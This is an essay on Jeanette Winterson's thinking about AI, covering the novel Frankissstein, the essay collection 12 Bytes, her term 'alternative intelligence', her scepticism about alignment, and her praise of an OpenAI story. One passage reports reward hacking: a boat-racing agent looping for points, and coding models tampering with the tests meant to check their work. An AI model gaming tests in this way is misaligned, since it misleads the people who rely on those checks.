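# Jeanette Winterson on AI as "alternative intelligence"

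## Who is Jeanette Winterson, and what does Frankissstein say about thinking machines?

Jeanette Winterson (born 1959) is a British novelist and essayist who has argued since 2021 that AI should stand for "alternative" rather than "artificial" intelligence. She became known with *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), a novel based on her youth as a lesbian in a Pentecostal family in the north of England. According to The Booker Prizes, her parents raised her to be a missionary. This upbringing bears on her view of AI because she recognises the old religion in the new technology. In Literary Hub's *Jeanette Winterson and Mark O’Connell on the Future of Humanity*, a 2019 exchange with O’Connell, who wrote a book about people who hope to outlive their bodies, she listed ideas the two share: the body is temporary, the world is not our home, and some non-biological part of a person lives on.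 An AI character entered her fiction in *The Stone Gods* (2007). According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Winterson, Jeanette*, colonists in the novel leave a planet much like Earth for a fresh one and destroy its plants and animals. In a later part, set after a third world war, the heroine has the job of educating Spike, a "Robo sapiens".

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley argued for it in a 1957 essay, and proposals now range from smart implants and genetic modification to mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Transhumanists see such enhancements as steps towards a posthuman future, in which the leading form of intelligence is no longer biologically human. Supporters of uploading argue that a mind is a pattern of information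 carried by the brain, so a detailed enough scan could capture it and a computer could run it after the brain has died. Cryonics, the storage of dead bodies or heads at very low temperatures, is meant to keep the brain intact until such a scan is possible. Winterson told O'Connell that she thought cryonics would soon be as obsolete as the cassette tape. She was more interested in the larger promise of outliving the body. In the introduction to *12 Bytes*, her 2021 essays on AI, she quotes a critic's phrase for the blessing that people in the Old Testament seek from God, "More life into a time without boundaries", and asks whether computing will offer the same thing (New Statesman, 2023).

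### Two stories, two centuries apart

Winterson tried these ideas out in her novel *Frankissstein: A Love Story* (2019). Mary Shelley narrates one half, about the wet summer of 1816 on Lake Geneva when she began *Frankenstein*. In Shelley's book, published in 1818, the scientist Victor Frankenstein gives life to a creature made from dead bodies and then deserts it. The other half of Winterson's novel is set in Britain and America during the Brexit years. Ry Shelley, a transgender doctor in a Manchester emergency department, falls in love with Victor Stein, a professor of AI who wants to free minds from bodies. Ry also brings Stein amputated limbs for his research. Ron Lord, a coarse and funny counterpart to Lord Byron, sells sex robots and invests in Stein's project.

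The historical half of the novel also concerns machines. Mary has visited a Manchester factory and seen workers move as repetitively as the machines they served. When her friends discuss the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed the new looms, she warns that an invention cannot be uninvented. Yet she also hopes for rescue. After her husband, Percy Shelley, reads her his poem on the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, in which cavalry charged a crowd demanding reform in Manchester, she wonders whether people might "by some artful intelligence find a better way". The phrase "artful intelligence" shares its initials with "artificial intelligence". *Imagining the End of Capitalism*, published on the critical site Booker Horror, which has no connection with the Booker Prize, quotes the passage.

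### Stein's case for leaving the body

Stein makes his case in a lecture at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. *The Future of Humans in a Post-Human World* (Ciompi, 2022), an article in *Between* named after the lecture, follows it closely. Stein sorts life into three types. Evolution alone shapes the first. Humans belong to the second, which partly designs itself, since we train our brains and hand tasks over to machines. The third designs itself completely, and its intelligence, and perhaps its consciousness, will no longer need a body.

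Stein then argues that the change would be no great loss, because biologists no longer treat *Homo sapiens* as a special case and a human being, like a frog or a plant, can count as a processor of data. He adds that the species has a poor record, citing climate change, mass extinction, habitat destruction and "extraordinary brutality". He thinks a world run by AI would end the divisions between male and female, black and white, rich and poor.

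Stein concedes that people will build the first superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any person) and put their own prejudices into it. Even if it is the worst possible copy of its white male designers, he says, it will begin to correct the errors when it first upgrades itself, because humans will programme the future only once and the machine will manage itself afterwards. This is the weakest step in the lecture. He explains who will be in charge after the first upgrade, but gives no reason to expect that a machine judging by bad standards would find fault with those standards.

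Stein offers human beings uploading. Sheppard (2019) quotes his explanation to Ron Lord in *Reanimating “Frankenstein”*, her review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. When Ron's body wears out, Stein says, he will upload Ron's data, "the sum of who you are", and Ron will become a file that can go into one form after another. Stein thinks Ry has already shown the way by changing their body to match their idea of themselves, and he asks whether everyone would not be better off with that power.

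Several characters in the novel reply to Stein. At the lecture, a woman in the audience asks what is so smart about the end of the human. Ron raises the question of who should be revived by asking whether Stein would defrost Hitler's head if he had it in a bag. Ry makes a deeper objection, telling Stein that "all our faults", including vanity, prejudice and cruelty, will go with people whether they move into the cloud or onto an artificial brain. In *Ian Mond Reviews Frankissstein by Jeanette Winterson*, his review for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Mond connects Ry's remark with what he takes to be the book's central theme, that technology has never been much good at making us better people.

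Ry's point is strong because it holds even if uploading works. A faithful copy of a cruel man would also be cruel, and a copy without the cruelty would arguably no longer be the same man, which defeats the purpose of saving him. Stein's answer about self-correcting machines does not help, because it concerns an AI that rewrites itself, whereas uploading is meant to preserve people as they are. Stein would have to let the uploaded minds be rewritten too, which is not what he offers Ron.

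Ry also rejects Stein's use of them as an example. They tell him they altered their body "to get nearer to myself", whereas he wants to discard bodies altogether. Grigorovich (2025), in *Future Imperfect*, bases her reading of the novel on this difference. She observes that Stein admires Ry as a herald of the future, but when the two become lovers he insists that he is not gay and points to the anatomy Ry was born with. This contradicts his promise of a world without labels. Her account of Stein is persuasive, but one fictional professor is not enough to support her conclusion that transhumanism can only fail people whose bodies society already pushes to the margins.

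### The head of I. J. Good

Stein's experiment concerns a real person, the British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009), who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine cleverer than any human could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. In the novel, Good was Stein's teacher, and his frozen head is kept at Alcor, a real cryonics company in Arizona. Stein asks Ry to fetch it. Ry opposes the experiment, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Chapters 8-13 Summary*, but the head still reaches Manchester.

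The laboratory is in a bunker under the city, part of a 1950s telephone exchange that the government built to survive an atomic bomb. Two robots there, named Cain and Abel, have been practising on a mouse's brain. The plan is to remove Good's brain, slice it, scan it layer by layer and upload the result. Stein shuts Ry and the others in the bunker's old staff pub, lowers the flood barrier and carries on alone.

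The power then fails across Manchester, and the city's computers lose millions of gigabytes of data. The others escape. When Ry and a journalist return, someone has emptied the laboratory, and Stein has vanished without leaving a body. Nobody in the book finds out what happened to him. He may be dead, or he may have uploaded himself. The essay on Booker Horror even considers that he may have set off Good's intelligence explosion. Wrobel, in *Underground Manchester as urban palimpsest in Jeanette Winterson’s Frankissstein*, stresses the irony that electricity, which brings the creature to life in the *Frankenstein* films, goes out here, and that an experiment aimed at the posthuman sends the city back to a time before computers.

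### How far Stein speaks for Winterson

Readers have disagreed about this, and Winterson's own remarks partly explain why. Wrobel compares the novel with *12 Bytes* and finds that Winterson expresses several of Stein's opinions there in her own voice, including the hope that living alongside other intelligences will loosen our ideas of gender. Wrobel calls Winterson a transhuman enthusiast. O'Connell, who had heard Winterson speak at a conference, also told her she seemed closer to transhumanism than he had expected.

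But in the same exchange Winterson described Victor Frankenstein and her own Victor Stein as visionaries who would sacrifice the love, community and stability that make life worthwhile for most people. Asked whether she would upload her consciousness, she replied "Not sure", because eternity had always seemed a long time to her and she wanted to know who would be in charge of her downloads. She later told the *Independent*, in an interview about *12 Bytes*, that she would love to do it (Cripps, 2022, *Jeanette Winterson*). When Kirkus Reviews asked her in 2019 whether she was for or against AI, she answered that in her book the human dream always turns into the human nightmare, and added, "But we could try."

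Winterson seems to give Stein her excitement but not her doubts, which she gives to Ry, Mary and the hecklers. It is therefore a mistake to quote his lecture as her opinion, although she shares some of his hopes.

### A message in a bottle

Winterson first read *Frankenstein* at about 20. When she reread it decades later, after she had begun to follow robotics and AI, it seemed to her a different sort of book. In many interviews she has called it a message in a bottle that had to wait two centuries for readers who could use it. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Frankissstein’ author Jeanette Winterson gives new life to the monster* (2019), she says that people alive today will be the first to live alongside "a self-created life form", and that this one will be made of code instead of body parts from the graveyard. She was still calling the novel a message in a bottle four years later, in The Irish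 Times' *Jeanette Winterson* (2023).

Winterson blames Frankenstein for what he does after making his creature, whereas people commonly read Shelley's story as a warning against making one at all. He does not name the creature and "doesn't bother to educate" it, she says in Publishers Weekly's *Just Biology* (2019). She concludes from this that machines will need to do more than process data and must also find out "what it is to be human". She also told O'Connell that she worries about machines learning from today's data, which is full of racism and misogyny that people mistake for objective fact.

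This reading of Shelley is about half right. The creature does get an education, by teaching himself from books he finds. Loneliness ruins him, because Frankenstein runs from him and will not give him a companion, and other people drive him away. Winterson knows this, and remarks elsewhere that the monster isn't allowed love. But her emphasis on education fits machine learning better than it fits the 1818 novel, and it leaves open what it would mean to abandon a computer program.

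*Frankissstein* does not settle that either, because it leaves out the creature's side of the story. In *on Frankissstein*, published in The Georgia Review, Julie Carlson, a scholar of the Romantic period, calls this omission Winterson's riskiest choice. She suggests that Winterson had in a sense already told that story in a 2011 memoir of her own childhood. The novel instead has scenes set in 1818 in Bedlam, the London asylum, where a patient who says he is Victor Frankenstein meets Mary Shelley. In this metafictional encounter, he tells her that he is the monster she created and begs her to unmake him. She cannot, because he has never lived and so cannot die, and the idea he stands for is already out in the world. Shelley does at least visit her creation, which her own Frankenstein avoids doing for as long as he can.

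### Reception

*Frankissstein* made the 2019 Booker Prize longlist, and most reviewers liked it. Mond found it enormously funny and thought its patchwork of styles suited a book about a patchwork creature. In *Nicole Abadee reviews Frankissstein*, for the *Australian Book Review*, Abadee found the love story moving, admired how carefully Winterson writes about being transgender, and took the line "We're not ready for the future you want" as Winterson's verdict on Stein. In *Brave New Transhumanism*, Jeffries (2019), a retired family doctor, came away reassured that nobody can yet reproduce love as data. Sheppard called the novel spellbinding but so dense with ideas that she sometimes found it hard to breathe.

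In *Jeanette Winterson’s Frankenstein update suffers from an identity crisis*, written for the *New Statesman*, the novelist Benjamin Myers (2019) complained that Winterson crams her ethical questions into preachy, implausible dialogue between Stein and Ry. He found the structure chaotic and the book neither funny nor reflective enough for satire. He also thought its main question, what becomes of humans once something more advanced replaces them, gets lost among scenes of bedroom farce. His complaint about the dialogue is fair. Stein lectures even in conversation, and a reader who wants rounded characters will tire of him. The complaint about the farce is less fair, because the sex-robot salesman is the one who thinks to ask about Hitler, so the farce carries part of the argument.

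Ciompi's reading is the most useful for readers interested in the novel's ideas about AI. He points out that Stein talks about a new kind of being, but none appears. The attempt to join nature and technology changes only how some ordinary, unenhanced people behave towards other ordinary people, living and dead. This is slightly overstated, since Winterson never rules out that the upload worked, and Ciompi himself grants that Stein may have reached his digital eternity. But the reading fits what Winterson shows. Mary is left to look after the memory of her drowned husband, and Ry searches for Stein for a few days before accepting the journalist's invitation to dinner.

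## What does she mean by "alternative intelligence"?

Winterson uses "alternative intelligence" to mean a non-human way of thinking that could offer what human thinking has failed to provide. She proposed the name in *12 Bytes*, published in July 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. The book grew out of a long private interest. She recalls in *More Life Into a Time Without Boundaries* that she read *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in 2009. Kurzweil predicts superintelligent machines and an end to our biological limits. Winterson read the book twice, then followed the subject every week through science magazines and the financial press.

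The twelve essays fall into four parts. The first covers the history of computing, from punch-card looms and Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about programming a computer, to the smartphone. In the second, Winterson looks to Buddhism, vampire stories and Gnosticism (an ancient religious movement that saw the material world as a trap for the spirit) for other ways of thinking about matter and death. The third covers sex dolls, robot companions and gender, and the last covers the future and ends with love. A later edition has an extra chapter.

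### The argument for the name

In the passage that introduces the name, which Penguin published as an extract, Winterson writes that people separate themselves from one another, usually in hierarchies, and from the rest of nature by believing they are superior. She argues that this has put the planet in peril, and that people will fight over whatever resources remain. She thinks we need all the intelligence we can get, human or machine, "to wrestle the future out of its pact with death", meaning war, climate breakdown or probably both. She therefore suggests that "alternative" may be a more accurate word than "artificial".

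She then argues that intelligence need not be biological. She answers the objection that people have bodies and machines do not by saying that much of what matters in modern life isn't embodied anyway, and that children already form bonds with teddy bears. She expects today's AI to lead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that can take on any task and set its own goals. She told the *Independent* that AI "will not be a tool for long; it will be a life ...".

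In *The AI future is rosy*, a 2021 review for The Spectator Australia, Steven Poole quotes her hope that such a life-form will be cleverer than we are but "unmotivated by the greed and land-grab" typical of our species. She expects it to be a kind of Buddhist, with no attachment to objects and an interest in how things connect. It could then help us look after the planet, share food and consume less.

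Winterson replaces "artificial," which describes how AI was made, with "alternative," which describes what she hopes it will offer. She does not always use the new term for the same thing. According to the description of her TED talk, she uses it for a future in which human and machine intelligence meld. In that partnership, humans would still have the faults that made an alternative necessary.

Winterson does not see every alternative as an improvement. In an essay quoted in Devanny's *Radical and Regressive* (2026), she complains that companies market sex robots as "Alternatives to a relationship with a woman. Alternatives to women." Devanny, who studies speculative fiction, finds the same doubt in the novels. Spike, the robot in *The Stone Gods*, is the most advanced member of a space crew and calls gender "a human concept", but her makers built her to be beautiful and the male astronauts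 use her for sex.

### Does consciousness need matter?

Winterson discussed the idea again in *The Art and Science of AI*, a conversation with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, at the Sydney Writers' Festival on 21 May 2025. UNSW Sydney's transcript contains her fullest recent account of it. The two spent much of the evening on what AI might make of us, and also argued about whether art needs suffering.

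Winterson hopes for much more than a useful machine. She told Walsh that humans may not have finished evolving and that AI could be "our next jumping off point". She also thinks that religious believers and scientists, who separated at the Enlightenment, are now asking the same question, "is consciousness obliged to materiality?" In her account, believers have always answered no, while scientists used to answer yes and now answer "probably not". She wonders whether religious people who spoke of angels, spirits and life after death were using the only language they had to describe a future that technology will bring about. She admits that her upbringing may have ingrained this idea in her and that it could be "an optimistic delusion".

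The claim about science confuses independence from biology with independence from matter. Many philosophers and computer scientists think that a mind could run on silicon as well as on brain cells. Such a mind would not need a biological body, but it would still need hardware and electricity, which an immortal soul is supposed to exist without. An uploaded mind would stop if the power failed, as it does in *Frankissstein*. The myths are weak evidence as well, because people who feared death would probably tell such stories whether or not they were true.

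Her case for alternative intelligence doesn't depend on AI having an inner life. A system without one might still find a fairer way to share a river than any government has thought of.

Walsh said he was attached to his body, and reminded her that some early AI researchers believed in embodied intelligence, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. Winterson agreed at once, and said an uploaded mind would be "very partial", not a replica of anyone, because we understand so much through our bodies. Near the end she said she would not upload herself because she was too old.

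She had sounded keener in 2021, when she told the *Independent* that she would love to leave behind a body "made of meat". But the change is smaller than it looks, because in that interview she was imagining that the technology already worked, and in Sydney she still thought that "something" of a person would live on.

The concession partly supports and partly weakens her argument. If thinking depends on the body, then a machine with no body, or a very different one, will probably think differently from us, which supports the word "alternative". But the machine will also lack what people learn from being hungry, ill or afraid, and it would need to understand those things to be much help.

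### "Never mind aligning AI with our values"

In Sydney, Winterson compared her term with "autonomous intelligence", which she attributed to the physicist Max Tegmark. She said she preferred "alternative" "because we need some alternatives". Her argument also requires autonomy, the ability to act without human direction, because a machine that only carried out its owners' wishes would be no alternative to them. But a machine that chooses its own goals may choose ones that are bad for us.

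The usual response to that danger is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Winterson has little patience with it. She told Walsh that people panic and say we must align AI with our values, but then you look at Gaza and Ukraine and think, "what values?" A little later she said, "never mind aligning AI with our values", and proposed that we bring AI in "to do it a bit differently". UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity* presents this as an exchange in which Walsh defends alignment, but in the transcript Winterson brings the subject up, and Walsh never makes the remark the article attributes to him.

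Winterson is right that "our values" is a vague phrase, and that a machine which copied human conduct would copy our wars. But our conduct is not the same as our values. She mentions Gaza and Ukraine because she thinks the killing there is wrong. That judgement is itself a human value, which many people share and governments fail to act on. An AI that did things differently without that value could easily do them worse. She wants an AI with better values than the ones the world is run on, and getting it would still be alignment, probably of a harder kind.

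Winterson raises the question of AI alignment, without using the word, in *The Future of Us*, which she wrote for a 2023 stage version of *The Matrix*. She asks how we will teach "our non-bio companions" to turn away from domination while we go on dividing the world into winners and the wiped-out.

Walsh asked her why she was so optimistic, given all the dangers they had listed. She first said, "I think it's mental illness". Her serious answer was that she would never have got out of a hard start in life without optimism, and that humanity has "always just about got through". Neither point is strong evidence about AI, because we hear mostly from people whose optimism worked out, and humanity can look back on its record only because it survived. She added that if we took away all the technology, people would still go on killing each other and wrecking the place. That is a reason to want something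 different, but it doesn't show whether AI would be better.

### A machine without greed

Winterson's best-known point in favour of AI is a list of what it lacks. It has no sex and no skin colour, she told Walsh, it "doesn't believe in a sky god", and nobody can bribe it with yachts, power or cocaine. This is true of computers, as it is of simpler machines, but a lack of bad motives does not supply good ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine without greed might still grab land, energy and money, because they are useful for most goals. People could also still bribe whoever gives the machine its orders.

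Another difficulty is that Winterson thinks people lack compassion, and a machine that feels nothing seems unlikely to supply it. She complained to Walsh that Descartes, looking for something he could be certain of, settled on the fact that he was thinking and never said, "I know I love you". She argued that once philosophers had pushed love aside, people lacked the compassion to deal with the harm their inventions did, such as the misery of the early factories. Yet she also told Walsh that AI can simulate emotion but cannot feel it, because it has no limbic system, the part of the brain most associated with emotion. She did say that there may be other ways of experiencing such emotions, and a machine could perhaps act kindly without feeling kind. But someone would have to train it to do so, which is again the problem of alignment.

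It is also doubtful that the machine would be very different from us. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, mostly written by people, to produce text of its own. Winterson half accepts this, and told Walsh that humans too are "trained on data", by family, school and books. Although she insists that AI has no sex, she wants to replace "hallucinate", the usual word for chatbots making things up, with "machinesplain", because the men who built them made them answer like a man who cannot admit he doesn't know. Walsh agreed that the confident manner was a design choice, but the joke still describes a machine that has picked up a very human failing.

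Cheating is a more serious failing. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI described a well-known case involving an AI system it had trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Language models that write code have similarly tampered with the tests meant to check their work.

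None of these systems cheated out of a desire for money. In the boat race, the researchers had rewarded points instead of finishing, and coding models may also have learned some of their shortcuts from human writing. Whatever the cause, a system that doesn't want money can still behave like an employee who pads expenses because nobody checks the receipts. Later systems may do better, but only if people work out how to prevent the cheating.

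Winterson gives a partial answer in *The Future of Us*: "There is no inherent bias in a machine – how can there be?" She argues that the bias is in the data and the goals we set, and that the dystopias we fear are amplifications of our own behaviour. Her example is algorithms in health care, recruitment and policing that treated the world as if it consisted of straight white men. She is right to hold people responsible, but her argument works less well as a defence of the machine. A language model's training data, the text and other material from which it learns, shapes everything it does, and without training it can do nothing useful, so the model can't be considered neutral apart from its data. And if AI amplifies our behaviour, it reflects us more than it offers an alternative.

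The political theorist John Keane objects to the idea of neutrality on other grounds. In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture he gave in Spain, Keane (2025) notes that Winterson sometimes calls AI tools "neutral" and says that only our use of them matters. He responds by citing the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who argued that print, radio and television shaped the people who used them. Keane's example is the mobile phone, which has changed how we remember numbers, find our way and spend our time, whatever we use it for. He is right about this, and Winterson's own essays on surveillance and sex dolls support him by describing products that change their users.

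Devanny quotes Winterson's warning that "unless we can change the fixed ideas in our heads", AI could easily become the disaster that so many people fear. In the vampire essay, Winterson makes Ry's objection to Stein in her own voice, worrying that people who live for centuries will stay as violent and greedy as before. This makes her argument circular, because we need an alternative since people have failed to change, but the alternative will be good only if people change first. She could avoid this by showing that a small change in people, such as better data and stricter rules, could produce machines that help with the larger one. Winterson says that cooperation must replace competition, but she doesn't explain how that would happen.

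### What the critics made of *12 Bytes*

Many reviewers enjoyed the book. Poole called it very funny and admired the way Winterson interprets the hype about new technology through much older stories. She compares IBM's quantum computer, which sits in a black glass box behind heavy doors, to a god in a temple that only priests may enter. Poole found it hard to imagine how AI could be worse than us, but it could be if it had our aims and none of our tiredness or pity. Stubbings, in *The internet of things*, her review for the *Australian Book Review*, praised Winterson's account of how the Industrial Revolution and the sidelining of women in computing led to today's inequalities. She also highlighted the idea that data sets are stories, so a machine trained on stories by and about men will strengthen the prejudices in them. But after watching humanity respond slowly to Covid-19 and the climate,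 Stubbings was far less hopeful than Winterson. Fantasy Literature's *12 Bytes* recommends the book, though it finds some of the early essays superficial, and rates the essay on vampires among the best.

Others, such as the blogger Terence Eden, wanted more rigour. Eden thought the essays read like casual blog posts and covered familiar ground. In *Book Review* (2023), he responded to Winterson's remark that women are not interested in sex robots. He said she overlooked the romance scams that prey on lonely women and the attachments women form to virtual characters. His point is fair, and the popularity of chatbot companions has since strengthened it. He still recommended the book as a friendly introduction for beginners.

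Critics most often complained that Winterson's hopes do not follow from her evidence. Book Marks' *12 Bytes*, a digest of reviews, quotes a critic who called the book "a kind of techno-evangelist sermon" that ignores its own catalogue of manipulation and surveillance. Thomas-Corr (2021), in *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*, found the optimism naive and even insincere, and accused Winterson of blurring the AI that exists with an AGI that may never arrive. Thomas-Corr also cites the scientist Janelle Shane's view that AI was closer in brainpower to an earthworm than to a human, which has aged badly. But the distinction between existing AI and AGI still holds, because the harms Winterson describes come from real companies and products, while the benefits she hopes for depend on a mind that nobody has built.

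Patrick Allington is more sympathetic in *Freewheeling Futures*, an essay for the *Sydney Review of Books*. He says Winterson chooses to be optimistic, partly because AI is not going away. He thinks *12 Bytes* complements *Atlas of AI*, in which the scholar Kate Crawford traces the industry's mines, energy use and labour. He likes Winterson's playfulness and range, but he doubts that a machine which makes its own decisions will be a Buddhist, and he asks how the move from competition to cooperation would happen. He writes that he wants to believe her, but that it is "a very big ask."

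Two readers questioned Winterson's use of the word "intelligence". The novelist Joanna Kavenna, who called the essays agile and fascinating, asks in *Wittgenstein for Robots* what we mean by intelligence, and whether we can understand it in people or machines without a settled theory of consciousness. She observes that most AI mimics and models and does not ponder the meaning of life. Keane goes further and calls the case for "alternative intelligence" unconvincing because, he says, Winterson never defines intelligence and overlooks how many kinds humans already have. He mentions the intelligence of dancers, musicians and linguists, of people who understand the land they live on, and of women working out together why they are angry at how men treat them at work.

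This is the best objection to the name. If human intelligence already takes so many forms, then some of the alternatives to the thinking that leads to war are human, and we might try listening to people who think in those ways before we build a machine. Winterson could reply that people have had these other forms of intelligence for thousands of years and wars have continued. Keane also thinks people should stop talking about "AI" as one thing, since a thermostat, a war game and a virtual pop star have little in common, and he credits the wide range of examples in her book with helping to show why. But her new name has the same problem, because it also covers everything from a chatbot to a future god.

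Keane also attacks her posthuman hopes, which he regards as a worldly version of the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to return and carry off the saved. Winterson draws the comparison with religion herself. His stronger point is that the world's 8.14 billion people will still have bodies for the foreseeable future, and that a third of them have never been online. He exaggerates when he says that the book calls for an end to *Homo sapiens* and takes little interest in how to live well on Earth. Several of its essays address that question, including the ones on women's work in computing and on love.

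## Why did she praise a story written by AI, and were her critics right?

Winterson's hopes for AI had mostly concerned machines that nobody had built, but in March 2025 she had a real piece of machine writing to judge. On 11 March Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced on X that the company had trained a model that was "good at creative writing", though he was not sure how or when OpenAI would release it. He said this was the first time that AI writing had really struck him. He also posted a story of about 1,170 words that the model had written in response to the prompt "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. The *Guardian* also published the story, along with an article by Winterson that called it "beautiful and moving".

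The narrator is a chatbot. It begins by admitting that it has instructions to follow, then invents a woman, Mila, who has lost a man, Kai. Mila gives it Kai's texts and emails so that it can answer in his voice, and asks what he would say about the marigolds he always planted too early. When she asks whether it gets better, the narrator replies, "It becomes part of your skin". It explains that it didn't feel this, but "a hundred thousand voices agreed". Mila's visits dwindle and stop, and an update takes away some of what the narrator knew. Throughout the story, it breaks off to remind the reader that there is no Mila, no Kai and no marigolds, only a prompt. Near the end it decides what its own grief might be: "not that I feel loss, but that I can never keep it".

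Engineers also use "loss" to mean the measure of a model's errors during training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *They Took MY Job?*, the head of OpenAI's creative writing project, who posts as Roon, enjoyed the double meaning. The post reprints the story and reactions to it.

### Winterson's reasons

In *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram quotes the main points of Winterson's article. She accepts that machines cannot feel, but thinks they can be "taught what feeling feels like". She finds beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding" and its "reflection on its limits". She also argues that literature lets readers live beyond what they could know from direct experience. She writes that people always want to read what other people say, but that they are going to live around "non-biological entities" whether they like it or not. On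 this view, a machine's account of what it lacks is worth reading because no person could give it, which fits her idea of an alternative intelligence.

Two months later, in Sydney, she was less enthusiastic. When Toby Walsh told her that her praise had surprised him, she answered, according to the transcript from UNSW Sydney, that ChatGPT was at the moment "really banal", like "an endless Spice Girls song", and that a sonnet it had written for Walsh's book was rubbish. She said Altman's story interested her because "it had structure". She teaches writing at the University of Manchester and sees a lot of terrible work, and she said she would have been quite happy to find this story on her desk because "we could work with it". She added that she had not wanted to do the usual thing and pour scorn on it.

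Calling the story a promising draft is much weaker praise than calling it "beautiful and moving", and easier to defend. Even then, Winterson had little to say about how to improve it. When Walsh asked what advice she would give ChatGPT, she said she would tell it, "it's a pity you're a machine".

She admired the story mainly because, in her view, it understands its own limits, but what the narrator says about itself casts doubt on this. Jim Phelan of Ohio State University and the Danish narrative theorist Stefan Iversen discussed the story on the podcast Project Narrative (2025). Phelan noticed that the narrator loses its memory with every reset and yet remembers Mila in detail. Iversen noticed that it says its instructions were to "above all, be original", which Altman's prompt does not ask for, and he takes this as a trace of hidden instructions from OpenAI. He may be right, but the narrator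 also recalls a technician's remark about the smell of the server room. The technician is almost certainly made up, and the line about originality could be too.

Some of the narrator's self-description is accurate, such as its statement that it will "flatten back into probability distributions", which is roughly how a language model works. But a model can learn to write such a sentence from the many articles that explain language models. Winterson picked out the story's best theme, but the narrator's confessions are as fictional as Mila and are little evidence of what the model understood.

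### The critics

The novelist Lincoln Michel doubted that Winterson liked the story as much as she said. In Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM*, he complains that she gives its contents one half-hearted paragraph and seems to love "the idea of loving an AI story". He then reads it as he would read a student's work. He says the premise is fine, but the story only repeats it in new metaphors. Mila stops coming, and we never learn whether she has recovered, despaired or got bored. The narrator presents the existence of the prompt as a twist, after revealing it in the first sentence. One short passage goes from nails to a magic spell to scaffolding to dyed cloth. Michel thinks any other plant would have done as well as the marigolds, because the model chose nothing on purpose.

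In The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*, Max Norman finds more slips. A heart "at rest" should not have an "anxious" pulse, and the narrator says that pronouns "were never meant for me" in a paragraph that starts with "I". He argues that readers will struggle to care about the narrator's grief because the model cannot care. In ArtReview's *Sam Altman’s AI Short Story, Reviewed*, Michelle Santiago Cortés objects to the story's tone. She hears a self-pitying voice that sympathises with human grief to win sympathy for itself, and she thinks it suits Altman because he also wants us to like him.

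Some of the criticism is unfair. Ingram, who thought the story pretty good, points out that Shakespeare got away with a mixed metaphor in "to take arms against a sea of troubles". Patrick McKenzie, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the story the first "genuinely moving meditation on grief and loss" he had read that was not written by a human. Michel himself liked the passage about the update and conceded that he might not have known a machine wrote the story.

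His complaint that it goes nowhere is harder to answer. Phelan and Iversen, who began by making the best case they could for the story, came to much the same view. Iversen's phrase was "too much meta and too little fiction". Kai shrugs at the frost and says, "some things don't mind the cold", but frost harms marigolds, and he makes the same mistake every year. A good writer could have made something of a man who was always wrong about frost, but here the mistake only provides a nice line.

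Michel's argument from intention is weaker than his reading of the story. He says that people can learn to write with intention and language models cannot, but one flat story from one model in 2025 can't establish that. He would presumably object to a machine's story even if he found nothing wrong with it. The programmer Simon Willison gave a reason to object that does not depend on the quality of the prose. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he doesn't want to put effort into reading something unless a human has first put in the effort to make sure it is worth his time. Altman did at least choose this story and vouch for it, but nobody does that for most machine prose.

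*OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears*, a column in The Irish Times, disagreed with both sides. It argued that nobody should judge the story as if it had appeared in *The Stinging Fly*, an Irish literary magazine, because AI fiction demands "a new type of literacy". Winterson attempted such a reading when she took an interest in the narrator's limits. But Altman had said the model was good at creative writing, and Winterson had called the story beautiful, so it was reasonable for Michel to apply the usual standards.

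### Does art need suffering?

Walsh's own objection came from the songwriter Nick Cave. People had sent Cave dozens of songs that ChatGPT had written in his style, and Walsh read Cave's response aloud in Sydney. Cave says that songs "arise out of suffering" and that data doesn't suffer. He thinks a great song comes from someone reaching beyond their limitations, and that ChatGPT, which has been nowhere and endured nothing, has none to reach beyond. He allows that it may one day write a song that is indistinguishable from an original on the surface, but says this would still be "a kind of burlesque".

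"That's fair enough. But it's not right," Winterson replied. She agreed that great art has come out of suffering, and said that this is "all we know now". She argued that people have to turn their suffering into something, but that it doesn't follow that they must suffer to be authentic. She mentioned small children, who can be happy before they have suffered, and the myths of a golden age that she finds in every culture. When Walsh asked her what great art had come out of non-suffering, she named none and said that this was not her point.

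Winterson is right about the logic. Every great artist has suffered, but so has everyone else, and we can't tell from the history of art whether the suffering was necessary. The golden-age myths are weak evidence, as are the stories of angels and life after death.

However, the OpenAI story still depends on human suffering. Its narrator says that its network has "eaten so much grief", which is close to the truth, because the model learned to write about mourning from people who had mourned. If the story moves us, it does so by drawing on their pain. Winterson's argument leaves room for a being that makes art in a world where nobody has suffered, but a model trained on human writing doesn't fit that description.

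Cave's argument has a different weakness. If a machine's song could pass for a human one, then the suffering behind the human song doesn't change what a listener hears. His remaining claim is that songs matter to us partly because somebody lived through something and then sang about it. Many people feel this, and may go on feeling it however good the machines get, but it gives no reason to expect that machines will write badly.

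### "She was right then"

Walsh also brought up Ada Lovelace, who wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing took up Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. As Ingram explains, Turing reduced the objection to the claim that a computer can never surprise us, and answered that computers do surprise people.

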